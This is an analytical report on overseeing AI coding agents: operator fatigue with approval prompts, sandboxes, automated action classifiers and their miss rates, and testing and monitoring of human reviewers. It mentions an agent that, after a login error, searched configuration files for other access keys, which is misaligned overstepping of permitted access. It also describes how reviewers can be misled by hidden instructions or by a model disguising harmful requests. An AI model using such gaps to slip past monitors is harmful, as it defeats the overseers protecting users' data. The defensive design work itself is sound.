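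Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

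The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. An operator gets much the same kind of feedback whenever she approves a command and nothing goes wrong. Caruso and colleagues did not study approval prompts, but two hundred harmless approvals a day could plausibly cause a similar shift, making her more reluctant to refuse. Feedback helped people in some of the vigilance and code review experiments, so its effect probably depends on whether it reveals errors or only confirms that they are rare.

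The rarity of harmful actions strengthens the case for selecting prompts well. In the engineer's day, 2% of her prompts are harmful if she gets all 500, compared with 13% if she gets the riskiest 60. If fatigue played no part, and she missed 30% of the harmful actions she saw in the first case and 12% in the second, about three would get through either way. With 60 prompts, those three include two that the software never shows her. The calculation favors sending 60, because the 12% comes from radiologists reading cases of which half had cancer, but it still shows that rarity alone can cancel much of the benefit of asking about everything.

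### Measurements to replace the assumed curve

Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to data from real reviewers. A developer can do the same for one product by inserting safe versions of known harmful actions into operators' ordinary work. The following measurements would show whether most of the formulas' assumptions hold.

- *The catch rate at the start of a session.* The formula sets it at 100%, which no experiment on agent supervision supports. If it is low, fewer prompts won't make approval safe.
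- *The point at which the catch rate starts to fall, how fast it falls and where it stops.* The test has to run at least as long as the longest real day, since the two versions of the radiologists' curve differ only after reading 100.
- *Recovery.* In the formula the engineer never recovers during the day, and in FALCON the simulated person recovers fully overnight but not before. Testing operators before and after breaks would show whether 100 prompts in two sessions are easier than 100 in one.
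- *Refusals of harmless actions.* If an operator's false alarms fall along with her catches, she has probably become more reluctant to refuse, rather than worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.
- *The number of harmful actions the software sends at each setting.* The engineer's day assumes 6 in the first 30 and 8 in the first 60. A developer can check such figures by having several people label a sample of actions, including some that ran without a prompt.

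The developer should also record the time of day, the hours worked and the number of agents running, because all three tend to change with the prompt count. To help separate these effects, the developer can place the test actions at random points in the session and follow the same people throughout.

Harmful test actions have to stay rare, or operators will expect them and catch a larger share of them than they would in normal work. This limits how many catches and misses a developer can record, and there may be too few to estimate a whole curve of miss rate against workload. Comparing miss rates at two realistic workloads, such as 60 and 200 prompts a day, takes much less data and may be enough to choose between them.

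## Choosing controls

Once a developer has marked the critical tasks and estimated the misses, they have to decide how to prevent the harm. ISO 14971 ranks the options much as the usability standard does. The manufacturer first tries to make the design safe, then adds protective measures such as guards, automatic cut-offs and alarms, and uses information and training only for the remaining risk.

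This order suits tired operators because the controls that depend on them least come first. An account without access to the customer records protects those records whatever the engineer approves, and software that blocks deletions works as well late in the afternoon as it does in the morning. Instructions and training work only if the engineer remembers them.

When judging how much an approval prompt will achieve, a developer should rank it with information and training rather than with protective measures. The software holds the action back until someone answers, but it relies on the operator to judge whether the action is safe.

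### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox is an enclosed environment in which a program can work freely but can't affect anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code with two boundaries. The agent can change files only in the folder where it is working, and it can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both, even for scripts that the agent starts. Both boundaries are needed because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret keys it can read, and an agent that can change any file could break out of the sandbox and connect to any server.

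This sandbox would at first have stopped the agent from deleting the customer's records, which were outside the project folder. But when Claude Code needs access to something outside the sandbox, it notifies the user, who can allow it. The engineer would get far fewer prompts, but she could still approve the deletion by pressing Enter. For the worst classes of harm, the developer should make sure that a single keypress can't grant access outside the sandbox.

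Credentials need the same treatment. In the web version of Claude Code, the user's real login for the code repository stays outside the sandbox. The agent gets a substitute that works only with an intermediary program, which checks that the agent is uploading to the right place and then adds the real login. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the reasoning from a later Anthropic post: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". Agents do look for credentials; in one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other access keys.

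The third kind of safe design makes actions reversible. The agent can work on a copy, move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or wait ten minutes before sending an email. If the copies are kept overnight, a tired operator has until the next morning to notice her mistake. Reversal can't help with a leaked password or a message that someone has already read.

These controls all have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Data can also leak through the connections that remain open. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures that included such leaks. Backups take up storage and may preserve data that a customer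 has asked the company to erase.

Narrow access can also lead to workarounds. If the agent keeps failing because its account lacks the permissions it needs, the operator may give it her own login, which leaves it with more access than before. The developer should therefore count how often the limits block legitimate work and widen access where this happens often.

### Having software review each action

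Some risky actions have to remain possible, because an agent that can never touch anything important is of limited use. Software can review those actions in place of a person. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

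Anthropic describes three routes an action can take:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's standing rules allow, although auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any program run.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review and undo them later.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a language model that decides whether to block the action.

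The classifier's first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second pass reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. The second pass compares the action with more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside, then checks for exceptions and the user's consent. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit it to delete a whole batch of them.

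The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It left out the file contents because attackers can hide instructions in them. In tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it received both.

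When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The software hands the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the run if nobody is there.

Anthropic published these error rates with the original design:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
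| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes the tool bearable but less safe. The first pass alone would block about 17 of the engineer's 200 harmless actions each day, while both passes together would block about one. But the two passes together also miss about two and a half times as many overreaching actions as the first pass alone.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, but the test used deliberately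 ambiguous requests, a different workload from Anthropic's.

Auto mode's classifier also doesn't check edits inside the project folder, so an agent could overwrite customer data stored there without any check. Auto mode relies on version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, to make such edits reversible, but a developer has to confirm that version control covers the customer data.

### Comparing the classifier with a person

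Whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what oversight it replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the planted commands from its experiment with 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its rate stayed flat as sessions went on. The table applies these results to 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

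| Reviewer | Harmful actions let through, out of 20 | Harmless actions stopped, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 0 | 0 |
| Auto mode | 2 to 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic's testers, whole session | 17 | Not reported |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 19 | Not reported |
| Someone who never reads | 20 | 0 |

The most important comparison is between auto mode and an attentive operator who has a manageable number of prompts and a stake in the outcome, but nobody has measured how well such an operator reviews. She would do better than the testers but not perfectly, so she could be much better or much worse than auto mode.

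When both checks are used, the operator may catch few of the dangerous commands that the software misses. In the experiment, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those (5%). They caught 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%), so commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

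Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

OpenAI combines automated review with a sandbox in its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 prompts.

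The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security, since testers found ways to mislead it. They also say it isn't reliable against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Running a command before deciding on it

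Like the human operator, neither reviewer can tell from a command such as "python3 setup.py" what the script will do. The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and lists which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. A language model compares this list with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

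On 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. But the agent safely completed fewer of the tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%). The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on another company's model, so the real product may perform differently. In a closer comparison, Caper replaced the built-in classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models, and harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

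The gap was much wider on a second set of 102 tasks, in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks under Caper and 62.7% under auto mode. The researchers built these tasks to expose this weakness, so the first set is a better guide to ordinary work. But the second set shows why the list of effects matters. Each harmful task had a harmless twin with an identical command, and Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the list and only 1.0% with it.

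Caper protects only what the snapshot covers. If a command has to reach a real server, a realistic trial run risks real consequences. A malicious program could also run harmlessly during the trial and do damage later.

### Letting users write the rules in advance

Standing rules keep working when the operator is tired, so it seems ideal to let her write them in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

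One group approved every action individually. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated reviewer first | User-written rules |
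|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when prompted. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule, so the rules themselves were not too lax.

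Every action that involved private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. Yet 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose to be prompted ("ask"), and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know in advance that every such action would be overreach, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But for an overloaded operator, "ask" postpones the decision from a time when she can think to one when she may not be able to.

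It isn't clear why people who wrote rules then approved more. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because anyone who chose "never" received no prompt, so the people who answered were the more permissive ones. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many users might welcome. The rules also didn't reliably save time once the researchers counted the time spent writing them.

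In the automated reviewer's group, the software referred ten actions to participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants should have refused those seven, but they still approved 46% of them. Fewer and better-chosen prompts are therefore not enough by themselves, because a reviewer that finds the right actions can still lose much of its benefit when it leaves the decision to a person.

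The experiment took people about 11 minutes on average, so it can't show whether a rule written in the morning protects an operator who is exhausted by evening. An "allow" or "never" rule should protect her, since she doesn't have to do anything more once it is set. The interface could encourage such rules by showing which actions a choice would cover and how many prompts to expect. It could also suggest a narrow rule after the operator gives several similar answers, such as allowing messages to one particular colleague.

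### Ranking prompts and blocking outright

Hospitals have tried showing their most serious alerts differently from the rest. In a 2009 study, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals whose prescribing software used the same information about drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. Doctors complied with all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them, and with 34% at the other.

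The ranked system forced the 100% compliance by not letting doctors continue until they had dropped one of the drugs. The middle rank is more informative, because doctors could override those alerts at both hospitals. They complied with 29% of these alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the one that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what is known about habituation.

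Blocking an action outright can itself cause harm. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Doctors gave up the order 57% of the time with the block, compared with 14% with an ordinary warning. But the block delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the trial stopped early.

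A block on an agent could similarly delay an urgent repair to the payment system. Before adding one, a developer should ask what happens if the block is wrong and how quickly someone can make an exception. The exception should be narrow. In auto mode, the classifier never approves sending secrets outside the company, so a user who has a good reason must run the command herself or leave auto mode. Leaving auto mode removes its protection from everything else the agent does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a narrower exception. A user can override a refusal for one exact action and one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse if policy forbids the action.

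For the engineer's four agents, three ranks would probably be enough. The software would block any deletion of live customer records unless a second person approved it on a separate page. It would prompt her about changes to files with no saved copy. It would let test runs and recoverable edits go ahead and only log them. The developer has to keep the top rank small, because every team will want its own actions there, and operators will soon see a crowded top rank as routine, like the single list it replaced.

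### Helping the operator with the decisions that remain

The remaining prompts should be few and serious, and the operator needs to understand each one quickly. Each should state what will happen and whether she can undo it, as in "Permanently deletes 3,200 files in the customer records folder. No backup exists", rather than just "Run cleanup.sh?" A trial run like Caper's could supply this information, although nobody has tested whether people who see it refuse harmful actions more often. The agent's justification should come after the effects, if at all, because persuasive evidence can lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

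Even clearly worded prompts can fail to stop overreach. In the experiment on user-written rules, every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but people still approved at least 40% of the overreach. They understood what the agent would do but did not compare it closely enough with their request. A prompt could therefore show the original request beside the proposed action.

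*Friction* means making an approval deliberately slower or harder. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the operator record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption her approval rests on. For the deletion, the software could require her to pick the folders she expects to lose from a list, and refuse the request if her choices don't match what would be deleted. That is better than having her type "delete", which she would soon do without thinking.

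Friction, such as a deliberate delay before the operator can respond to a prompt, has to be rare. A thirty-second delay adds two and a half minutes a day if there are five prompts, but an hour and forty minutes if there are two hundred, and the operator would then look for a way to turn it off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance, so a developer who judges a prompt by user satisfaction may remove the friction that makes it effective.

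*Batch review* lets the agent finish a piece of work and then show all its changes together. This reduces interruptions and makes an odd item easier to spot, such as one folder of records among nine temporary ones. But the operator may check the first item and approve the rest, as nurses did when they scanned one package four times. Batches should contain only changes the operator can undo.

*Limits on prompts or agents* control the load directly, but the developer must decide what happens when an operator reaches the limit. Further actions should wait or go to a colleague, because letting them run without review would be worse than having no limit. This slows the agents and gives the employer a reason to fix the underlying problem. No study gives a safe number of agents per person, and the best share of actions to send to an operator depends on how well she and the software perform. A developer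 can start with a low limit and raise it if tests show that is safe.

*Breaks, rotation and shifts* address tiredness and long watches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three, as well as alternating between work with and without the AI, which may also preserve skill. Their recommendations draw on other fields, and nobody has tested these measures on people supervising agents. Breaks restored accuracy in Mackworth's task, where almost nothing happened, but they may help less when an operator has learned that nearly every prompt is harmless. Rotation also creates handovers, so the next operator needs a record of what each agent is doing and why.

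*A safe default* determines what happens when nobody answers. Refusal is the obvious choice for irreversible actions. Based on the experiment on user-written rules, its author suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. That would spare the operator many keypresses, as long as the action really is reversible. Refusal isn't always safe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. The developer should have the agent get every approval before it starts such a job.

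Training is the last control to consider, but some mistakes can't be fixed without it. An operator who doesn't know that a semicolon can introduce a second command may miss that command even when she is well rested. Training her to notice when her attention is fading is less promising, since urging Mackworth's volunteers to concentrate didn't help them.

### Whether to remove the operator or redesign the job

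The companies that sell coding agents want to take most decisions away from the operator, arguing that prompts make people less safe as well as slower. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users take the same shortcuts as Claude Code users, such as blanket approval and overly broad rules. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that with auto mode the main risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". The experiment with 1,053 testers supports this claim for planted, clearly dangerous commands.

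Mitchell and colleagues start from the same failures but reach a different conclusion. They think supervising agents wears down the overseer, so they want developers to consider her needs as important as the agent's abilities. Besides friction, breaks and rotation, they want employers to stop rewarding sheer output and to separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. The engineer, for example, was a poor choice to judge the request to free disk space because she wanted the space.

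Training agents on users' approvals could also create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Their work would then be harder to check, and approvals would become even less informative. This risk is plausible but has not been observed. Still, it gives developers a reason not to treat approvals from late in a shift as evidence of good work.

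Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools and explanations will not solve the problem, because operators seldom study explanations closely and no interface can make up for an exhausting schedule. They add that nobody has yet shown that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now.

Despite their different conclusions, Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues both want limits on what agents may do alone and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two sides mainly disagree about how good a human reviewer could become. Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering ordinary prompts, not with rested people answering a few well-designed ones. Mitchell and colleagues haven't shown that their redesigned job would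 produce a better reviewer either.

The evidence favours automated review for routine actions. An operator who approves 200 harmless steps a day adds little safety and loses the attention she needs for the dangerous one. But automated review would still leave her a few decisions. At the rate in OpenAI's example, the engineer's 200 daily prompts would shrink to about one, and she would be out of practice when a difficult question arrived, as Bainbridge described. As developers automate more decisions, the proposals of Mitchell and colleagues become more important for those that remain.

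### Matching controls to causes

A control that works well against one cause of failure may do nothing about another. Sandboxes, narrow credentials and backups limit the damage from every cause below, so the table lists them only where they are the main remedy.

| Cause of failure | Controls that address it | Controls that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep or long hours | Automated review; shorter shifts with a proper handover; holding irreversible requests until the next day | Clearer wording alone; reminders to be careful |
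| Too many prompts or agents | Automated review; a limit on agents per person; batch review of reversible work | Friction on every prompt; a shorter day with the same number of prompts |
| Declining vigilance on a long watch | Automatic alarms; short watches; breaks and rotation | Telling the operator to watch closely |
| Habituation to harmless prompts | Fewer prompts; ranking by severity; a different action for approving dangerous requests | A holiday; the same warning on every prompt; "ask" rules |
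| The prompt hides what the command does | A trial run that lists the effects; a sandbox | Rest; more time to read; a second reviewer with the same text |
| The operator turns the prompts off | Removing needless prompts; permissions that are narrow and expire; a sandbox that stays on | Warnings in the manual; a block with no quick route for exceptions |
| The operator lacks the knowledge to judge | Training; effects in plain language; regular practice without the agent | Breaks; a limit on prompts |
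| The operator wants the action to go ahead | Approval by someone with no stake in it; outright blocks for the worst actions | Her own "ask" rules; more explanation from the agent |
| Nobody answers | Refusal by default; getting approvals before the job starts | Better wording; friction |

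## Testing with loaded operators and monitoring after release

A clearer prompt or a limit on agents helps only if it changes what the engineer does at half past six, so the developer has to watch people who are as tired and overloaded as she is.

Medical device makers test with users in two stages. *Formative evaluation* happens during development and helps the maker improve the design. It can use rough mock-ups and a few people, who may think aloud as they work. *Summative evaluation*, which FDA calls human factors validation testing, comes at the end and checks whether the intended users can use the finished product without serious errors.

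FDA's 2016 guidance, whose process the August 2026 revision left largely unchanged, recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Participants should resemble real users, which normally excludes the maker's own employees. They should perform every critical task on the final design, with distractions and competing tasks if real users would face them. Their training should match what real users get, with a gap before the test because people forget. They should not think aloud, because that changes how they behave; an operator who has to explain each approval, for example, has to read the prompt first.

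The guidance sets no pass mark. Testing is meant to find which part of the interface led to an error, and even one serious error counts against the design if a change could have prevented it. FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix the fault in the next version, or extra training without data showing that the training works.

### A test for an approval interface under load

A developer could follow most of this advice and still test only rested people who each oversee one agent. Research on airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons, suggests that a test should vary both time and load, because a long test with a light load could miss a drop in performance. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous inspection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which screeners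 kept up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study, screeners caught a smaller share of threats as the session went on, but only when they were inspecting many images per minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes an earlier airport study in which performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high.

For the engineer's product, a test could run like this:

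1. Recruit 15 engineers who already supervise agents. Each works two full days on a realistic copy of a project, with a bonus for finished work so that refusing an action costs them something.
2. On one day they supervise one agent, which raises about 50 prompts. On the other they supervise four, which raise about 200. About half of the participants start with the busy day.
3. Plant one harmful request among the 50 prompts and four among the 200. The share is then the same on both days, which matters because people miss more when targets are rarer. On the busy day, two of the four come in the first two hours and two in the last two.
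4. Interrupt participants while they are reading some of the harmful requests and some of the harmless ones. If interruptions came only with harmful requests, participants would learn the pattern.
5. Rotate the harmful requests among participants, so that the hardest ones don't all come late in the day.
6. Record refusals of harmless requests too. Someone who refuses everything catches every harmful action but can't do the job.

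This gives 60 harmful requests on the busy days, 30 early and 30 late. Suppose participants catch 27 of the early ones and 21 of the late ones. Chance could plausibly produce even that gap, so the test would not prove that the late hour made people worse at catching them, but the developer would still have 12 misses to explain.

Most operators also see far fewer than two harmful requests per hundred in real work, so a bad test result is more informative than a good one.

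### Testing tired people

Developers can recruit people who already work long days and test them during their usual hours. They shouldn't keep volunteers awake to see what they miss. Participants should know beforehand that some requests will be simulated and possibly harmful, but not which ones. They should be able to stop without losing pay, and their employers should not see individual results. The warning will make participants more watchful than they would be at work, which is a reason to distrust a good result.

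Testing the product with tired operators lets them make their mistakes where no harm follows. Some people will object to testing tired people at all, but tired operators will use the product after release anyway, with real customer records.

When an operator is extremely tired, such as after twenty hours awake, the developer can skip the test and assume that she will miss the harmful request. Holding irreversible requests until the next day protects her whatever her miss rate is.

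The full test uses 30 paid working days, so a developer can't repeat it for every model update. A smaller formative test could use as few as four engineers during the last two hours of an ordinary workday, which is enough to find out whether people understand a new prompt when they are tired.

### Finding the cause of each error

After the session, an interviewer asks about every error in neutral terms, such as "What happened there?" If an engineer says she approved a harmful deletion because the screen cut off the path, the prompt should show the full path. If she meant to refuse but pressed Enter, the approval key should change. If she had stopped reading because every earlier request was harmless, clearer wording won't help much, and the developer needs to show fewer prompts. Some participants can't explain an error or never noticed it, so the developer also needs a log of what was on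 the screen and for how long.

The FDA gives a similar example of a user who ignores a device's overheating warning because the device has raised so many false alarms. The FDA lists reducing the false alarms as the first remedy, followed by a stronger warning in the manual and more training.

Sometimes the test itself causes the error. In another FDA example, participants don't check an expiry date because they don't expect a test to include expired parts. The maker can record this as a "test artifact" and leave the design unchanged. Participants in an approval test may also say they assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. A developer who accepts this every time can explain away every miss. FDA warns that many such explanations may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

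The FDA accepts that some errors will remain. In its example, people testing a blood-glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe, although they know the risk of infection, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because further interface changes probably wouldn't help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. A developer can't call the risk from unread approvals acceptable on the same grounds until it has tried showing fewer prompts and blocking some actions outright.

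### What 15 people can reveal

If a share *p* of users would make a certain error during the test, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants | Chance with 60 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | More than 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants draws on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those that the 60 people had revealed, and an error that 1% of users make would probably not have appeared. Fifteen participants are enough to find most common design faults, but if 100,000 people use the product, a thousand of them will make an error this rare. The developer can only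 find such errors by continuing to look after release.

### Planted test cases

Airports have long measured how well screeners catch rare threats during ordinary work. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows her whether the threat was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners therefore also see threats more often, which should help them catch real ones.

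The largest published test of the method is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with odds of passing about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score.

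The score is better for comparing people or periods than for estimating the true miss rate. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who catches 90% of planted images to catch 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also investigated this problem in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, and the data can't show whether screeners became more skilled or came to recognise the images.

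Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used much the same method for approval prompts, and a developer could use it in daily work. The software shows a fake dangerous request that does nothing if approved, waits for the answer, tells the operator it was a test, and then shows the real request. The fake request has to fit the agent's current work and use plausible folder names, or operators will spot it because it looks out of place rather than because it is dangerous.

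An operator who refuses a real attack may assume it was another test and tell nobody, so the software should notify her afterwards when a dangerous request was real. Airports have a related problem, since screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image.

### How many cases a developer needs

To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 5% of planted cases, a developer needs about 60 cases with no misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With one miss, the developer needs 93 cases. These figures assume that the cases are independent, so they don't apply to operators as a group if one careful engineer handles all 60 cases, because her results show little about her colleagues.

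Detecting a decline takes more planted cases. If operators catch 90% of them in one period and 80% in the next, the developer needs about 200 cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 per period.

If 1% of the engineer's 200 daily prompts are planted, she gets two planted prompts a day. She would take 100 working days to answer 200 of these, but a team of ten would take two weeks. A high miss rate shows up much sooner. If operators miss eight of the first ten planted prompts, the true miss rate is almost certainly above 40%, and the developer has no reason to wait for the other 190.

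Planting test cases becomes harder as the design improves. If automated review cuts the engineer's prompts to one a day, a single planted case each week would make up a sixth of the prompts she sees. She would come to expect it, and her catch rate would be a poor measure of how she handles real requests when no tests are running. At that rate, 50 operators would also need four weeks to answer 200 planted cases. A developer with many customers could pool their results, but a small company may have to rely on occasional simulated sessions.

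### Passive signals

Developers can also look for signs of declining attention in data they already have. This adds no prompts for operators, but none of these signs directly measures whether they would catch a harmful action.

| Signal | Possible warning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It rises over weeks or late in the day | The agent has improved, or operators have turned off the prompts they used to refuse |
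| Time per decision | It falls, or is no longer for complex requests than for simple ones | The operator knows the project better; a long time may mean she was at lunch |
| Requests for detail | She stops opening the full command or list of changes, even for serious actions | The prompt now shows enough; opening a list is not the same as reading it |
| Length and wording of comments | They become shorter or vaguer | The work contains fewer faults to describe |

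Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching the first three. Time per decision is probably the most useful, because nobody can read a forty-word request in half a second, so an approval that fast was at best a partial check. A slower approval doesn't show that the operator read the request, since they may have been looking at another window.

Reviewers' comments are the least promising signal to monitor. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) examined 10,104 comments from the same GitHub reviewers whose approval rate rose as they gained experience. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the wording was, how often comments mentioned specific code, and whether they asked for a change. None of these four measures declined consistently over the same period, and average comment length barely changed, from 17.6 words to 17.5.

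Yu and colleagues then tried sentence embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. A classifier used these to judge whether a group of five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's history. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on early and late groups, was about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, the paper's main measure, was 0.74, only slightly better than the 0.71 for always answering "late". The classifier mislabelled about six in ten of the early groups.

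The paper seems too generous in calling the change in a reviewer's embeddings a usable signal for monitoring. The classifier learned to recognise later comments, not careless ones, and a reviewer's comments will also change when they move to another part of a project. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how often comments mentioned specific code, so the wording of comments would make a poor early warning.

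A developer can test any passive signal, such as decision time, against planted cases. If operators miss more planted cases during hours when they decide quickly, decision time is worth monitoring in that product. If a signal is unrelated to misses, the developer should drop it, however sensible it seems.

### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Decision times and results on planted cases show how well a named employee works. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse such data to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their scores. Engineers who lose a bonus for each planted case they miss could warn one another about the latest one, or refuse anything unusual and leave the agents idle.

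*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how federal airport managers review each screener's results monthly and require retraining for those below a target score. Screeners also told their agency that parts of their separate annual tests made them anxious, which affected their performance. The agency split those tests into quarterly parts and added practice runs, and pass rates improved.

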